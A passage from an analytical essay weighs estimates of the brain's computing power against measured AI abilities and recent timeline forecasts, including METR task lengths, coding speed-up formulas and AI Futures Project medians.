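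Too little compute might explain why developers haven't built human-level AI. If the brain performs 1e21 FLOP/s, one lifetime takes 1e30 FLOP, and no company has come close to using that much in a training run. Byrnes would instead say that developers have enough compute but are using the wrong algorithm. The size of training runs can't show which explanation is right, so the evidence has to come from what the trained systems can do.

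### What success with little compute shows

In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of software tasks that take a human expert 12 hours. The estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR has few tasks that long. Of the 19 tasks expected to take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time, four of them reliably. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents have also built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take one person weeks or months. The agents' work was imperfect, and the developers had specified exactly what they wanted.

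In January, Cotra predicted that the 50% level would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, she expected it to exceed 100 hours.

A task can't require more compute than a system has used to complete it. Anthropic doesn't publish how much compute its models use, but a model would have to be millions of times larger than any known network to use 1e21 FLOP/s. So it is safe to say that a 12-hour programming task doesn't require 1e21 FLOP/s, although a brain might still use that much to do it.

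It is harder to draw a conclusion about everything the brain does. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that matching all of a brain's abilities takes 1e21 FLOP/s. Suppose they would have expected AI to do this much mental work on 1e14 FLOP/s with a probability of 60% if the true requirement is low, but only 20% if it is 1e21. After seeing it happen, they should lower the chance of 1e21:

0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.6) = about 4%

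But someone might think that the extra biology supports only abilities that AI still lacks. They would have expected success at programming almost as much with a high figure as with a low one. If their probabilities were 50% and 60%, the chance of 1e21 would fall only from 10% to about 8.5%. (All these probabilities are invented.)

A running model also benefits from the computation done in training, which turned an enormous amount of text into parameters that the model can use with little compute. A brain has to learn while it runs, so some of its compute goes to learning, which this comparison leaves out.

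### Abilities that AI still lacks

The brain learns from much less data than a large language model does. DeepSeek trained its model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. A person who heard three or four words every second for 32 years, without sleeping, would hear about 3.5 billion. The model was trained on about 3,000 times as many. People also learn from sight, touch and their own actions, so this exaggerates the difference, but few people hear anything close to 3.5 billion words.

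A person also keeps learning while working. Most AI systems have fixed parameters once training ends, and they rely on notes and the text in their context window to remember what has happened since. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Daniel Kokotajlo dismisses most claims about the limits of current methods, but finds those about data efficiency and continual learning the most plausible. He wouldn't be surprised if AI had come only a small part of the way to human level in either. He also thinks it plausible that AI will reach human level in both within a few years.

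These gaps matter to the biological dispute because much of the disputed biology concerns learning. Chemical signals, adjustable ion channels and synapses with several internal variables might all help an animal learn quickly without forgetting. AI's success at programming is weaker evidence about these mechanisms than about the compute needed to use what a system has already learned. This is the best remaining reason to keep some probability on high estimates of the brain's compute.

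It isn't a strong reason, though, because an AI system may need a better algorithm to learn from less data, and a better algorithm doesn't necessarily take more FLOP/s. For example, the more complex synapses that helped AI agents forget less at most doubled the program's running time.

Physical skill raises the same difficulty. Cotra expects AI to automate AI research before it can run the mines, factories and power plants needed to produce its chips, because those require robots with many different skills. But the weakness of current robots is poor evidence that such skills need enormous compute. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moravec's forecast, arguing that if enough compute were sufficient, supercomputers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders long ago. A spider's brain is so small that even a high compute figure per neuron gives a total that supercomputers can reach.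 Robots are more likely to lack data, good hardware or suitable algorithms than compute.

AI's abilities are also uneven within office work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* discusses both a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI and evidence that AI still struggles to run a business. Both kinds of work may need good judgement over a long period, but a proof is much easier to check than a business decision.

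Even a system with every human ability wouldn't transform society immediately. Companies would have to reorganise around it, and governments would have to permit its use. Governments tightly restrict nuclear power and human cloning, and they could restrict advanced chips too, since only a few very expensive factories make them. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projects that compute will keep growing until 2030, but lists tight regulation and a loss of investor confidence among the most credible reasons for a slowdown. If institutions determine how quickly change happens, a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute the brain uses could still be wrong by decades about when AI will transform society.

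### What forecasters use now

Most recent forecasts use measurements of AI systems to estimate how much compute is needed. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* keeps Cotra's idea of effective compute but replaces the brain comparison with METR's measurements of task length. It extends the trend in task length until AI could take over all of a company's coding, and infers how much effective compute that would take. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider this better evidence than the brain comparison.

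AI Futures Project forecasts a milestone it calls Automated Coder, when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In December 2025, its forecaster Eli Lifland had a median of mid-2032 and gave a 10% chance that the milestone would come after 2085. So a forecast can have a long tail without including any uncertainty about the brain. By the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

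Task length is also hard to forecast from, because nobody knows what length corresponds to full automation of coding, and forecasters disagree about how quickly the trend will accelerate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) therefore adds two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers, and gives the most weight to the speed-up.

The simplest version of this method assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. If U is the speed-up now, A is the speed-up that corresponds to Automated Coder, and d is the doubling time, then:

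time remaining = d × log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central values are a current speed-up of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These give 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months.

The present speed-up is uncertain. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated it at 4 on average, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. With a present speed-up of 1.04 and the other values unchanged, the remaining time rises from 21 to about 44 months. This difference of about two years is much smaller than the decades that can separate forecasts based on different brain figures. But the formula covers only coding and assumes that the trend continues.

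The forecasters have also had to guess what level of performance is enough, as Cotra did with the brain. Kokotajlo was struck that task length, revenue and speed-up all gave him nearly the same date, but he chose the values for all three. The update acknowledges that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume AI develops as fast as technically possible, so they leave out deliberate slowdowns.

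METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a simplified version of the same model with deliberately conservative assumptions. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research and development is late 2032.

Some forecasts still include a brain figure. Davidson's model and GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, both use Cotra's method to set the compute required for human-level AI. With recent data, Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, and GATE gives 2034 with its standard settings.

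These dates are close to those from forecasts based on task length and coding speed, though the milestones differ. With a brain figure of 1e21, Cotra's method would give dates about a decade later or more, well after those from measured trends. This is mild evidence against the highest brain figures, but only for the abilities the trends measure.
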